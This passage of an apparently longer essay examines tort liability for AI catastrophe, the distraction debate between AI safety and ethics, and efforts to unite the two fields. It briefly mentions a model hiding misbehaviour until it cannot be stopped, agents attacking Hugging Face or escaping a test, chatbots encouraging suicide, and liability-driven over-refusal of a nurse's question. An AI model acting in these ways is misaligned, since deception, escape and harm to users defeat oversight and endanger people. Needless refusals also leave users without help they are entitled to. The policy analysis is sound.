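No company or insurer could pay the damages for an event that killed a million people, so the law professor Gabriel Weil wants courts to collect the money earlier. If an AI system causes a smaller harm in a way that could easily have been far worse, the company would pay punitive damages for the catastrophe it risked (Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*).

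In its simplest form, the sum is:

extra damages per case = (chance of catastrophe × loss) ÷ chance of a compensable case

A *compensable case* is a harm small enough for the company to pay for. Suppose that releasing a model creates a one-in-a-million chance of a catastrophe costing $10 trillion, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of a compensable case. The expected loss from the catastrophe is $10 million. If a compensable case occurs, the court divides that $10 million by 0.001 and awards $10 billion. Before release, the company's expected payment is therefore $10 million, equal to the expected loss it imposes on everyone else, so it has a reason to spend up to that much on removing the risk.

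Weil's own formula, set out in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, can also divide the money among different plaintiffs:

S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

S is the plaintiff's punitive damages, and N is the expected loss from catastrophes too large to compensate. CP is the plaintiff's own loss, and CT is the total compensable harm the company should have expected. If only one case is possible, CT is CP times the chance of that case, so CP ÷ CT is 1 divided by that chance, as in the simple version.

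The last term adjusts for the injury's relevance to catastrophic risk. EP measures how much precautions against this plaintiff's injury would also reduce the risk of catastrophe, and EA is the average across all compensable harms. EP is 1 if halving the risk of the injury also halves the risk of catastrophe, and 0.2 if it cuts the risk of catastrophe by only 10%. If EA is 0.5, the first kind of case would get $20 billion in the example and the second $4 billion.

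Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial and deceives people into taking part. A hundred of them suffer $100,000 of harm each. The jury finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected loss of $2 billion, so each participant gets an extra $20 million. These extra damages cover the expected loss only if the trial was certain to cause such harm. If the chance had been one in ten, the company would have expected to pay $200 million for a $2 billion risk. The formula would then require $20 billion, because it divides by the harm expected beforehand, whereas Weil's example divides by the harm that occurred.

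### Do small harms reveal the same risk?

The proposal depends on warning shots, meaning smaller harms that can be punished before a catastrophe. In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) accepts that the proposal fails for catastrophes that are likely to arrive without one. For example, a model that waits to misbehave until nobody can stop it would cause no smaller harm to punish first.

It is doubtful whether chatbot deaths are warning shots for catastrophe. A model that encourages a suicidal teenager is doing something its developer trained it not to do, which might suggest that the developer could also lose control of a more powerful model. But Character.AI responded by keeping minors out of open-ended chats, which could prevent deaths without making the model any easier to control. Under Weil's formula, a family like the Raines might therefore get little extra in damages. The attack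 on Hugging Face is a better example of a warning shot, because the containment that would have stopped those agents should also help against more dangerous ones.

Companies might also suppress the warning shots without reducing the catastrophic risk. Weil concedes this danger in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* and relies on the relevance term to counter it. Dividing by the chance of a compensable case also helps, because the award rises as that chance falls. If a company cuts the chance to one in 10,000 and changes nothing else, the award rises to $100 billion and the expected payment stays at $10 million. But if the company can pay only $10 billion, its expected payment falls by 90%, to $1 million.

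### Can a jury estimate the chance?

Small changes in the assumptions produce very different awards.

| Chance of catastrophe | Loss | Chance of a compensable case | Extra damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | $10 trillion | 1 in 1,000 | $10 billion |
| 1 in 100,000 | $10 trillion | 1 in 1,000 | $100 billion |
| 1 in a million | $10 trillion | 1 in 10 | $100 million |
| 1 in a million | $80 quadrillion | 1 in 1,000 | $80 trillion |

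The last row is human extinction. At $10 million per life, roughly the value US agencies put on preventing a death, the award for eight billion deaths would be $80 quadrillion, which no company could pay.

Weil replies that juries already set damages for pain and suffering. They would hear experts from both sides, and tests of the model could show how likely it was to cause a disaster in particular ways. He also argues that any policy on AI risk rests on some estimate, and that a jury at least knows how the system failed. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, an interview with Filan (2024), he added that juries need not be accurate as long as their estimates are not systematically too high or too low. But nobody could tell whether they were, because there is no record of AI catastrophes to check verdicts against, whereas insurers can check their estimates of car crashes against actual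 crashes.

### Constitutional limits

US law has two further obstacles. One is that plaintiffs must prove malice or recklessness, which Weil expects to be impossible in most AI cases. State courts or legislatures could drop that requirement.

The other is constitutional, so a state cannot legislate it away. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would satisfy due process. Weil's clinical trial example has $10 million in compensation and $2 billion in punitive damages, a ratio of 200 to 1. A ratio of nine to one would allow $90 million, less than 5% of what he wants. Weil points out that some precedents allow more. In 1993 the Court upheld an award 526 times the compensation, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much greater harm. But that defendant had acted in bad faith, and a developer that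 made an honest mistake would have a stronger objection.

### Companies that cannot pay

Ketan Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor, co-wrote RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a 2024 guide to how existing law applies to large-scale harm from AI. In his 2026 article, he defends negligence against Weil's preference for strict liability, the rule that already applies to blasting with dynamite and keeping tigers.

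Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with assets of less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways. Both carry a 1% chance of disaster, but the disaster would cost $1 trillion in one case and $5 trillion in the other, and the riskier release is more profitable. Under strict liability, a disaster would bankrupt the developer either way, so it chooses the riskier release. Under negligence, it might escape liability by showing that it took care, which gives it a reason to choose the safer release. A developer already facing ruin may gamble on an even riskier product in the hope of earning enough to survive.

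Weil proposes compulsory insurance, with the required coverage rising with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer that could not persuade an insurer to cover a model, or investors to put up the money, could not release it. But he told Filan that policies usually cover at most about $10 billion, which is enough for the first award in the table but none of the larger ones.

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes to copy the liability rules for nuclear power. Developers alone would be strictly liable for certain catastrophes, with a cap to keep the risk insurable. Weil objects that this leaves the public to bear the worst losses. He thinks the arrangement makes sense for reactors because regulators know how to make them safe, but nobody knows how to make very capable AI safe. Chen et al. reach an intermediate position using an economic model, in which making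 companies pay more than the actual harm can improve their behaviour on ordinary risks, but regulation can do better on extreme ones.

### Proof, concealment and over-refusal

A plaintiff in a negligence case must show that the defendant's carelessness caused the harm. If OpenAI tested GPT-4o too briefly, for example, the plaintiff would have to show that longer testing would have prevented Adam Raine's death. Weil thinks that many such claims will fail because AI models are opaque, and that this is one reason for strict liability. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the rules of proof when the carelessness is clear and the injury is the kind it made more likely.

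He would also let a jury infer negligence from an egregious malfunction, such as a chatbot urging a user to die or an agent stealing. This rule would help plaintiffs who suffer either kind of harm, and courts could adopt it case by case.

Product liability would help victims of chatbot deaths and victims of AI catastrophes unevenly. Ramakrishnan notes that it applies only to things a company sells or distributes. A ruling that chatbots are products would therefore help bereaved families, but not the victims of a stolen model or of agents that escaped from an internal test, who would have to prove negligence instead.

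Any form of liability can discourage a company from investigating the harm its products cause. An internal study of suicidal users may save lives, but it also gives the next family that sues evidence that the company knew of the danger. Ramakrishnan regards this as especially bad for AI, because society depends on developers to discover the risks. This incentive would also work against the disclosures and audits that both safety and ethics researchers want. He suggests extra damages for companies that failed to look for a harm, failed to report it or hired no independent evaluators, though he doubts that any such fix would be enough without regulation that applies before harm occurs. His evidence comes from other industries, such as toxic chemicals, and nobody has measured the effect among AI developers.

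Liability can also make a chatbot refuse too often. Suppose that answering a nurse's question about overdoses earns the developer one cent and carries a one-in-a-billion chance of a $20 million judgment. The expected cost is two cents, more than the developer earns, so it has a reason to refuse even if the answer is worth $10 to the nurse and her patient. A negligence rule reduces this problem because a court can weigh the benefits to other people. Weil would keep strict liability and subsidise the kinds of AI that benefit the public. That could work for medical research, but it is hard to see how a government would subsidise individual answers.

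### Why bias and privacy claims fit poorly

Negligence law mainly protects people's bodies and property. Matthew van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung explained in Lawfare that the duties to avoid emotional and reputational harm are more limited. A job applicant rejected by a biased tool loses a chance at a wage but suffers no injury or property damage. The applicant probably doesn't know about the bias, can prove it only with data on other applicants, and may have lost too little to interest a lawyer.

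Such applicants do better under discrimination law. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge ruled in 2024 that a man who blamed screening software for more than 100 rejections could sue its vendor as an agent of the employers. Discrimination law has its own tests and remedies, and plaintiffs can win under it without showing that the software is a defective product.

Privacy claims face a similar problem. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court held that thousands of people whose credit files wrongly linked them to a terrorist list could not sue for damages in federal court, because the company had not sent those files to anyone. A user whose chats are stored in a badly protected database may likewise be unable to sue until someone steals the chats. Punitive damages for catastrophic risk would not help, since fixing a biased CV screener hardly changes the chance of a catastrophe.

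### Bills in Congress and the EU's new directive

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would settle the question from Garcia's case by classifying AI systems as products under federal law. People injured by an AI system and state attorneys general could sue for defective design or a missing warning.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, is aimed more at loss of control. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), it would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Hugging Face would be such a third party. Adam Raine was a user, so on that description the clause would not help his parents.

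The EU has already revised its Product Liability Directive to count software, including AI, as a product. The new rules cover products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A company is liable if a defective product causes death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property or the loss of personal files, and the injured person does not have to prove carelessness. A court can presume that the product was defective if the company withholds evidence. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect, a causal link or both.

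A European family in the Raines' position should therefore have an easier case. The directive will not make a rejected job applicant's case easier, because its preamble says that discrimination and breaches of privacy do not by themselves give rise to a claim. European privacy law has its own right to compensation. For discrimination, the European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022. It would have made it easier to get evidence from companies and to link their fault to an AI system's decision, and the Commission gave biased recruitment as an example of what it would cover. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement, so victims of a biased hiring tool still depend on each country's rules.

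## Whether attention to catastrophe takes attention from present harms

Legislators, regulators and donors can deal with only so many AI problems at once. If they spend most of their effort on catastrophe, a rejected job applicant may wait longer for help, even though no measure against catastrophe has harmed that applicant directly. Critics often made this *distraction argument* during the 2023 quarrel between AI ethics and AI safety, but they seldom set it out in full. It needs three premises:

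1. Attention, money and political time for dealing with AI are limited.
2. Talk of catastrophe uses some of them up.
3. Without that talk, present harms would have received what it used.

If all three are true, present harms get less than they otherwise would. Joy Buolamwini, who tested face-analysis systems with Gebru, warned in October 2023 that putting hypothetical harms first "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee also said exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, did not want speculative predictions to draw attention from nearer problems. His support for this concern is hard to reconcile with some critics' view that doomsday talk mainly serves technology companies.

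Opponents mostly dispute the last premise, arguing that alarm about extinction may also draw attention to present harms, as Häggström suggested, or that the resources spent on catastrophe might otherwise have gone to causes unrelated to AI.

Nature's 2023 editorial had argued that attention to catastrophe takes attention from present harms in a different way, through investment and the influence of executives. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions each causal step in that argument and offers a simpler explanation for the investment: ChatGPT made people want to invest in AI, and the resulting boom made more people worry about extinction.

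### What readers thought after seeing the headlines

The best experimental test is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). It reports three online experiments, run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in total. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

In each experiment, one group read five headlines, with their opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about AI's present harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times to keep the style the same across groups. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, or how much they would matter.

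The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause extinction by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Under the distraction argument, the same headlines should lower concern about present harms, but the results were mixed.

| Question about present harms | Effect of extinction headlines in the earlier experiment | Effect in the third experiment |
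|---|---|---|
| Could AI cause them? (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12, not significant after correction |
| How likely are they? (1 to 10) | +0.36, not significant after correction | +0.07, not significant |
| How much would they matter? (1 to 10) | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, not significant |

The correction allows for the number of hypotheses tested. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 in advance, and with that many, a few effects would probably look real by chance.

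The drop of 0.42 is the only result that supports the distraction argument. Its p-value after correction was 0.051, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05, and the drop did not appear again in the larger third experiment. It may therefore have been a fluke. It might also be specific to British people, since half the participants in the second experiment were British and everyone in the third was American.

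Whichever headlines they had read, participants in the third experiment thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. They thought both kinds of harm would matter about equally if they happened. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) likewise argue that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public engagement, whereas people become more concerned when they hear about lost jobs or damage to mental health. If they are right, warnings about catastrophe hold the public's attention less well than critics of those warnings fear.

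The experiments are a limited test of the effects of news coverage. Reading five headlines in one sitting is much less exposure than years of coverage. A newspaper that prints a story about extinction may also leave out one about a biased hiring tool. The experiments could not detect that loss, because the control group read nothing and the experiments did not test what editors choose to print.

### From readers to budgets and laws

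Survey participants can express high concern about both kinds of harm, but a foundation has to divide its money between them and a legislative committee has to divide its hearing time. Budgets and laws could therefore change even if ordinary people's concern stayed the same. Hoes worded the finding carefully in a University of Zurich statement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, concludes that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open whether funding, regulation and agenda-setting are affected. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

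Some grants to AI ethics groups grew after the risk of extinction from AI became news. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, three months after the statement on extinction risk, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year. Its support for Gebru's research institute rose from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. That November, ten American philanthropies pledged more than $200 million for work on AI's present effects.

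These figures are evidence against the prediction that funding would collapse immediately. But the foundations might have given even more if nobody had mentioned extinction, and the figures cover only a few donors in one year. Foundations can also take months to approve a grant, so a change in priorities might have appeared later.

Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of AI safety, also supports global health and farm-animal welfare, so the money it has spent on AI safety might otherwise have gone to malaria nets and better conditions for hens. A little of that money helped pay for Karvonen's work on hiring bias.

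The evidence on public attention is weaker. Google searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" rose after the spring of 2023, when extinction was in the news. But ChatGPT was only a few months old and GPT-4 had just come out, so people were searching for almost everything connected with AI. The increase makes it less likely that extinction stories drew much attention away from present harms, but it is unclear how much of the increase was due to those stories and how much to the new products.

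Governments have divided their attention between catastrophe and present harms in different ways. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as dangerous models. At Britain's AI Safety Summit a few days later, three of the four round tables on risk dealt with subjects related to catastrophe and one with threats to democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers said that national governments and existing international bodies were better placed to handle bias. Whether the summit's emphasis on catastrophe took attention from present harms depends on whether those governments and bodies dealt with those harms.

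### Britain's institute drops bias

The summit also launched the UK's AI Safety Institute. The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said it would explore every risk "from social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme, according to The Independent. On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) wrote to a parliamentary committee that it would study chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. He also warned that governments could not ignore the risk of harm from the models themselves.

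This looks like the displacement that critics had predicted, because the institute kept its work on catastrophe and dropped its work on fairness. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, was among the objectors in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. The government institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, told reporters that its focus "from the start has been on security", according to Fortune (2025). That is hard to reconcile with Sunak's description, although an institute with a wide official remit can still do narrow work.

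However, the change did not favour catastrophe over present harms in general. Kyle also created a team to work with the Home Office on criminal misuse, and named fraud and child sexual abuse, both present harms, among the institute's concerns. The new remit separates crime and national security from social harms such as discrimination. The AI Now Institute, a critic of the technology industry, saw the change as a turn towards defence and national security. Kyle also presented the change as a way to "unleash AI and grow the economy", which suggests that economic growth was a third motive.

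Kyle said in his letter that the department would deal with bias through other programmes, such as its Fairness Innovation Challenge. The challenge opened in 2023 with up to £400,000 for new projects, while the taskforce that became the institute started with £100 million. The gap shows that the government thought catastrophe more important than bias, but the £100 million might not have gone to fairness even if ministers had never worried about catastrophe.

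### Washington turns against both

The strongest sign of displacement in the United States predates Donald Trump's return to office. In November 2023 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets measurement standards, held a workshop to plan its AI Safety Institute. One proposed working group was called "Society and Technology". Oduro (2025), in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America’s Most Vulnerable*, recalls asking for every group to work on bias and discrimination. Instead, the Society and Technology group became "Safety & Security".

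In this case, an institution shifted a group's focus from social harms to security. The account is firsthand, but it comes from one participant, Oduro, who works for a research organization focused on technology's social effects. It does not establish why the group changed or what it would have achieved under its old name.

Safety also lost ground after Trump took office. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI. Axios (2025) reported that the administration was targeting the institute in its mass dismissals of new staff. In March 2025 the institute's outside research partners received new instructions. According to *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove 'Ideological Bias'*, a Wired report carried by EMEA Tribune, the instructions dropped "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the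 skills expected of partners. They also dropped work on labelling AI-made content, which could help people spot deepfakes, and asked partners to prioritise "reducing ideological bias".

The new instructions removed both safety and fairness, so the administration's hostility to regulation and to what it called ideology explains the loss of fairness better than concern about catastrophe does. Fairness lost more than safety, though. In June 2025 the U.S. AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It kept studying threats to national security, including some that could lead to catastrophe, but had no comparable place for work on discrimination.

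The institute's name has since changed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). NIST also revived the institute's consortium of outside organisations in 2026 and told The National (2026) that the group would now concentrate on "AI innovation and adoption", so promoting AI now takes some of the attention that once went to fairness and safety.

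### The 2026 midterm campaigns

*Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports a September 2026 poll in which 63% of American respondents saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. If such fears displaced everyday concerns, candidates for Congress should have had little to gain by talking about anything other than catastrophe.

Candidates talked mostly about everyday concerns. WilmerHale, a law firm, found candidates of both parties campaigning on lost jobs, electricity bills that voters blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. Greenwood (2026) reported in September, in *AI Data Centers Emerge as a Hot Topic for Political Ads*, that more than 700 candidates had run digital advertisements about data centres. A few campaigns did talk about catastrophe. One advertisement in Montana showed the safety researcher Paul Christiano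 warning that AI might cause human extinction.

Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 federal and governors' races with advertisements about holding technology companies to account. Tech Oversight campaigns for such accountability, so it has an interest in a high number. The report's search terms included "data center", "big tech" and "kids online" but nothing about extinction or loss of control, so the count cannot show how attention to accountability compared with attention to catastrophe.

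AI was still a minor issue for most voters. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), from the news site Transformer, cites a New York Times/Siena poll in which fewer than 0.5% of voters named AI or data centres as the issue that mattered most to their vote. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 3% called AI the country's most important problem. But technology and AI ranked sixth among topics in Democrats' advertising spending, just ahead of crime. Transformer concluded that AI mattered mainly by adding to worries about corruption, jobs and bills.

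Democrats won both houses of Congress. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judged that AI had not decided people's votes, except in some local races and ballot measures. More than 30 measures to restrict data centres passed. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* instead attributed the victories at least partly to voters' anxiety about AI and technology.

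The campaigns suggest that the public's attention to AI is not fixed, because the issue had moved almost nobody's vote in 2024 and now several worries about it drew attention at once. Money for AI safety may even have helped measures against present harms. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that political groups favouring AI safety had become a major source of campaign funds by October. These groups opposed an industry-backed group that had started with more than $100 million to discourage AI regulation. A legislator who fears the industry-backed group less can vote more freely on chatbots for children as well as on dangerous models, though nobody has yet traced such a vote to the money.

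Bias got much less attention than jobs or electricity bills. Neither WilmerHale's list of campaign issues nor Tech Oversight's search terms include it. If another subject took attention from biased hiring tools in 2026, it was more likely electricity bills than extinction.

Congress's time is harder to expand than public attention, and the new Congress will soon have to ration it. In *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) describe several Democratic camps. One wants to pause data centres and protect workers, another would start with widely supported steps such as limits on addictive features aimed at children, and a third wants independent audits of frontier models. A party insider told them there was no plan, only "various tribes warring in the dark". A bill on frontier models could use up the committee time that a children's bill needs, or the two could pass together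 because each brings votes the other lacks. Hearings and votes in 2027 should show which happens.

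## Proposals for a shared agenda and the objections to them

Legislators with little time would find it easier to act on AI if safety and ethics researchers asked them for some of the same things. Researchers have been proposing ways to bring the two communities together since at least 2019, and two recent studies measured how far apart the communities are.

### Who works with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined who writes papers together. They searched 102,329 papers from 12 AI conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking", and 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias". In a trial, each list also caught roughly half of the unrelated papers, so they used a language model to discard papers whose titles and abstracts were mainly about something else. This left 6,442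 papers. Two people checked 120 of the model's decisions; one agreed with 109 and the other with 113.

Roytburg and Miller counted a paper as pure safety or pure ethics if all its keywords came from one list, and as mixed otherwise. They classified authors by the same rule and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one camp. If authors chose partners at random, the figure would be about half.

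This figure seems not to account for the people in the middle, although 51% of authors with at least two papers were mixed. The study also reports that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations were with other safety researchers, and 68.2% of ethics researchers' were with other ethics researchers. For every link between the camps, those shares imply about 2.8 links within safety and 2.1 within ethics. That makes 4.9 internal links out of 5.9, or 83.1%, with no room for a mixed group. Roytburg and Miller apparently either left out the mixed authors or assigned each of them to a camp.

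They also warn that the connection between the camps is fragile. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest chains of co-authors that link safety to ethics. When the researchers shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of this fragility comes from the shape of the whole network, in which a few people write with very many others.

The study leaves out preprints and company reports, where a lot of safety research appears. It also misses researchers who read the other camp's work but don't write papers with its members.

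### Who discusses the other field

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) studied what AI ethics and AI safety researchers write about each other's fields. Their sample of 3,555 papers includes every paper from the two main AI ethics conferences since 2018 and a similar number of safety papers, some of them preprints. The language model GPT-6 Luna scored each paper from 1 to 4 on *engagement* (how directly the paper discusses the other field's positions) and *integration* (how far it combines the two fields' ideas). Scores of 3 and 4 counted as high.

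| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| Low engagement | Disengagement: 3,373 papers (95.4%) | Compartmentalised coexistence: 72 |
| High engagement | Radical confrontation: 32 | Critical bridging: 59 |

Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to be confrontational, which fits the asymmetry Häggström had noticed. Thirty-eight of the 59 papers that bridged the fields were safety papers.

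Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but their scores can't show whether anyone refused. Someone who studies how blurry photographs affect image classifiers may have no reason to mention AI ethics. The 95.4% figure shows that most papers stay within one field, which is normal in science and isn't evidence that their authors are hostile to the other field.

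The scoring is also uncertain. The researchers scored 272 papers themselves, and their agreement with the model was only moderate, at 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They then read the model's explanations and changed their own scores where the explanations persuaded them, which raised agreement to 0.68 and 0.62. The higher figures therefore partly measure how persuasive the explanations were. The check also covered only 100 of the disengaged papers. If just 2% of the papers the model classed as disengaged were really bridging papers, the number of bridging papers would more than double.

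A survey suggests that the communities disagree less about the risks than their papers imply. For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers and interviewed 17 of them. Technical researchers collaborated across disciplines least, but researchers from different disciplines rated the severity of four risks similarly. The group as a whole put biased decisions and human extinction in the more serious half. Most participants came through the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), whose conference exists to bring the two communities together, so they probably agree more than researchers in general.

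### Agreeing on a policy without agreeing on the reasons

People can support the same rule for different reasons. Constitutional lawyers call this an *incompletely theorised agreement*. Countries with very different philosophies adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in this way, and *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) proposed the same method for AI policy. The method suits urgent problems where the underlying disagreement is unlikely to end soon.

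One researcher might want limits on publishing risky AI research because criminals could use it, and another because it could hasten the arrival of uncontrollable systems, but they can still agree on the same rule. Stix and Maas also suggest military AI, disinformation, and protection from surveillance and manipulation as subjects for such agreements. Steve Bannon and Elizabeth Warren both opposed punishing states for regulating AI, which looks like a successful example.

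Stix and Maas acknowledge the drawbacks. Partners who have never discussed their reasons may fall out over the next question. Settling early on one policy may also cut off discussion that would have led to a better policy. If the partners agree only that AI should be "responsible", their agreement doesn't require companies to do anything.

Disagreement over the reasons for a measure can also keep groups from agreeing to support it together. The 2023 letter calling for a pause warned of propaganda and lost jobs as well as loss of control, and it asked for watermarks on AI-made content. Timnit Gebru and three co-authors supported watermarking but rejected the letter because they thought its talk of powerful future minds was fearmongering and hype. They might have signed a joint demand for watermarking alone.

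### Different labels and a wider view of safety

Researchers used to call present harms "near-term" and catastrophe "long-term". Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) argued in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* that it was a mistake to see the two as disconnected. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) objected in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* that people used the labels inconsistently. They replaced the labels with four separate questions, which Stix and Maas summarise as the capabilities, impacts, certainty and extremity that a researcher has in mind.

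Neither "near-term" nor "long-term" fully describes the risk that an AI model helps someone build a biological weapon. The harm could come soon and from existing systems, which makes it near-term, but it is also uncertain and extreme, which people associate with the long term. Häggström wants to drop the labels because many experts now expect the decisive advances in AI within years, which makes "long-term" misleading. Changing the labels would take almost no effort, but nobody has tested whether it leads to more joint research.

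A more ambitious proposal would change how researchers study safety. In July 2023 the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, published *AI safety on whose terms?* in *Science*. They argued that the mainly technical agenda was inadequate and that only a sociotechnical approach could limit both current and potential dangers. This means studying AI as part of the wider systems of people and institutions in which it operates, as Lazar's *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science* explains.

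*Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* proposes studying AI systems in the settings where people use them, in areas where the aims of those working on AI catastrophe and those working on present harms overlap. The setting matters in hiring, where Karvonen and Marks found bias that appeared only when the prompt included a real employer's details. For loss of control, a sociotechnical study might examine whether the employees who receive an alarm have the time and authority to stop an AI agent. But Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh find it unclear what "sociotechnical AI safety" means in practice and how it differs from existing safety research.

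### Shared tests and five shared problems

Roytburg and Miller propose that the safety and ethics communities share tests, venues and methods. A single test might require a model to resist jailbreaks and treat groups fairly. Conferences could hold joint sessions, require technical and social scientists to write papers together, and have both kinds of researcher review them. Safety researchers' interpretability tools could support bias audits, while ethics researchers' experience of involving the public could help decide whose values a model should follow.

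A joint test would need to report a separate score for each kind of harm. A model that scores 95 for resisting jailbreaks and 45 for fairness has the same average as one that scores 70 for both, but an employer and a biosecurity official would not consider the two models equivalent. One researcher Bo and colleagues interviewed complained about the field's "obsession with a single metric".

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh propose starting with problems that both fields already have. Another language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, sorted the arguments in the 163 papers outside the disengaged group into 15 themes, and the researchers drew five opportunities from the results:

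- working out together what an AI test can and cannot establish
- mapping how safeguards interfere with each other
- doing joint technical research on open models, covering both misuse and who controls access
- studying what happens when many AI systems interact, which only six of the papers discuss
- using public oversight to restrain the race between developers

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did not check this sorting against independent human judgement, so the list is a reasonable set of suggestions and not a ranking.

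### Mapping safeguards that interfere with each other

The mapping project is the most useful of the five because it would replace arguments about conflict with measurements. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite two known conflicts. Methods that make language models less toxic can bias their predictions against marginalised groups. A mathematical result shows that it is harder to build a system that both resists manipulated inputs and protects the privacy of people in its training data than to achieve either goal alone. Few researchers who know both fields work on such problems. About a fifth of the disengaged papers deal with robustness to attack, but none of the 59 bridging papers do.

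Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call for systematic studies without specifying a design. A simple one would compare four versions of a model: one without either safeguard, one with each safeguard alone, and one with both. Suppose these are the shares of harmless requests that each version refuses:

| | No weapons filter | Weapons filter |
|---|---|---|
| No toxicity filter | 2% | 3% |
| Toxicity filter | 4% | 9% |

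The toxicity filter adds 2 percentage points on its own and the weapons filter adds 1, so one might expect 5% with both. The actual figure in this example is 9%, so the interaction adds another 4 points:

interaction = (9 − 3) − (4 − 2) = 4

A developer that tested each filter separately would miss this interaction. The researchers would have to break the results down by group, since the extra refusals might all affect speakers of one dialect. They would also need to measure how many dangerous requests each version blocks, because the extra refusals might still be worth accepting.

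Ten safeguards make 45 pairs and 1,024 possible combinations, so nobody could test them all. Researchers could begin with the pairs that companies already use together. To test a commercial model, they would need the developer's help or an auditor with inside access.

### What the communities have tried

In November 2023 a workshop at Stanford brought together safety researchers and people who study fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics. Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024) says the workshop aimed to reduce both present and future harms. IASEAI has since held such meetings regularly, and in July 2026 its proceedings included Roytburg and Miller's study of the divide between the two groups.

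The conference has not yet removed the divide among its participants. Roytburg and Miller noticed that its call for papers still tended to put safety and ethics in separate tracks. One of Bo and colleagues' interviewees thought the 2026 meeting leaned towards safety because "the safety groups have money and presence". Another said the attempts to bridge the divide "didn't quite work this year". These are two people's impressions, and nobody has measured whether participants go on to work together.

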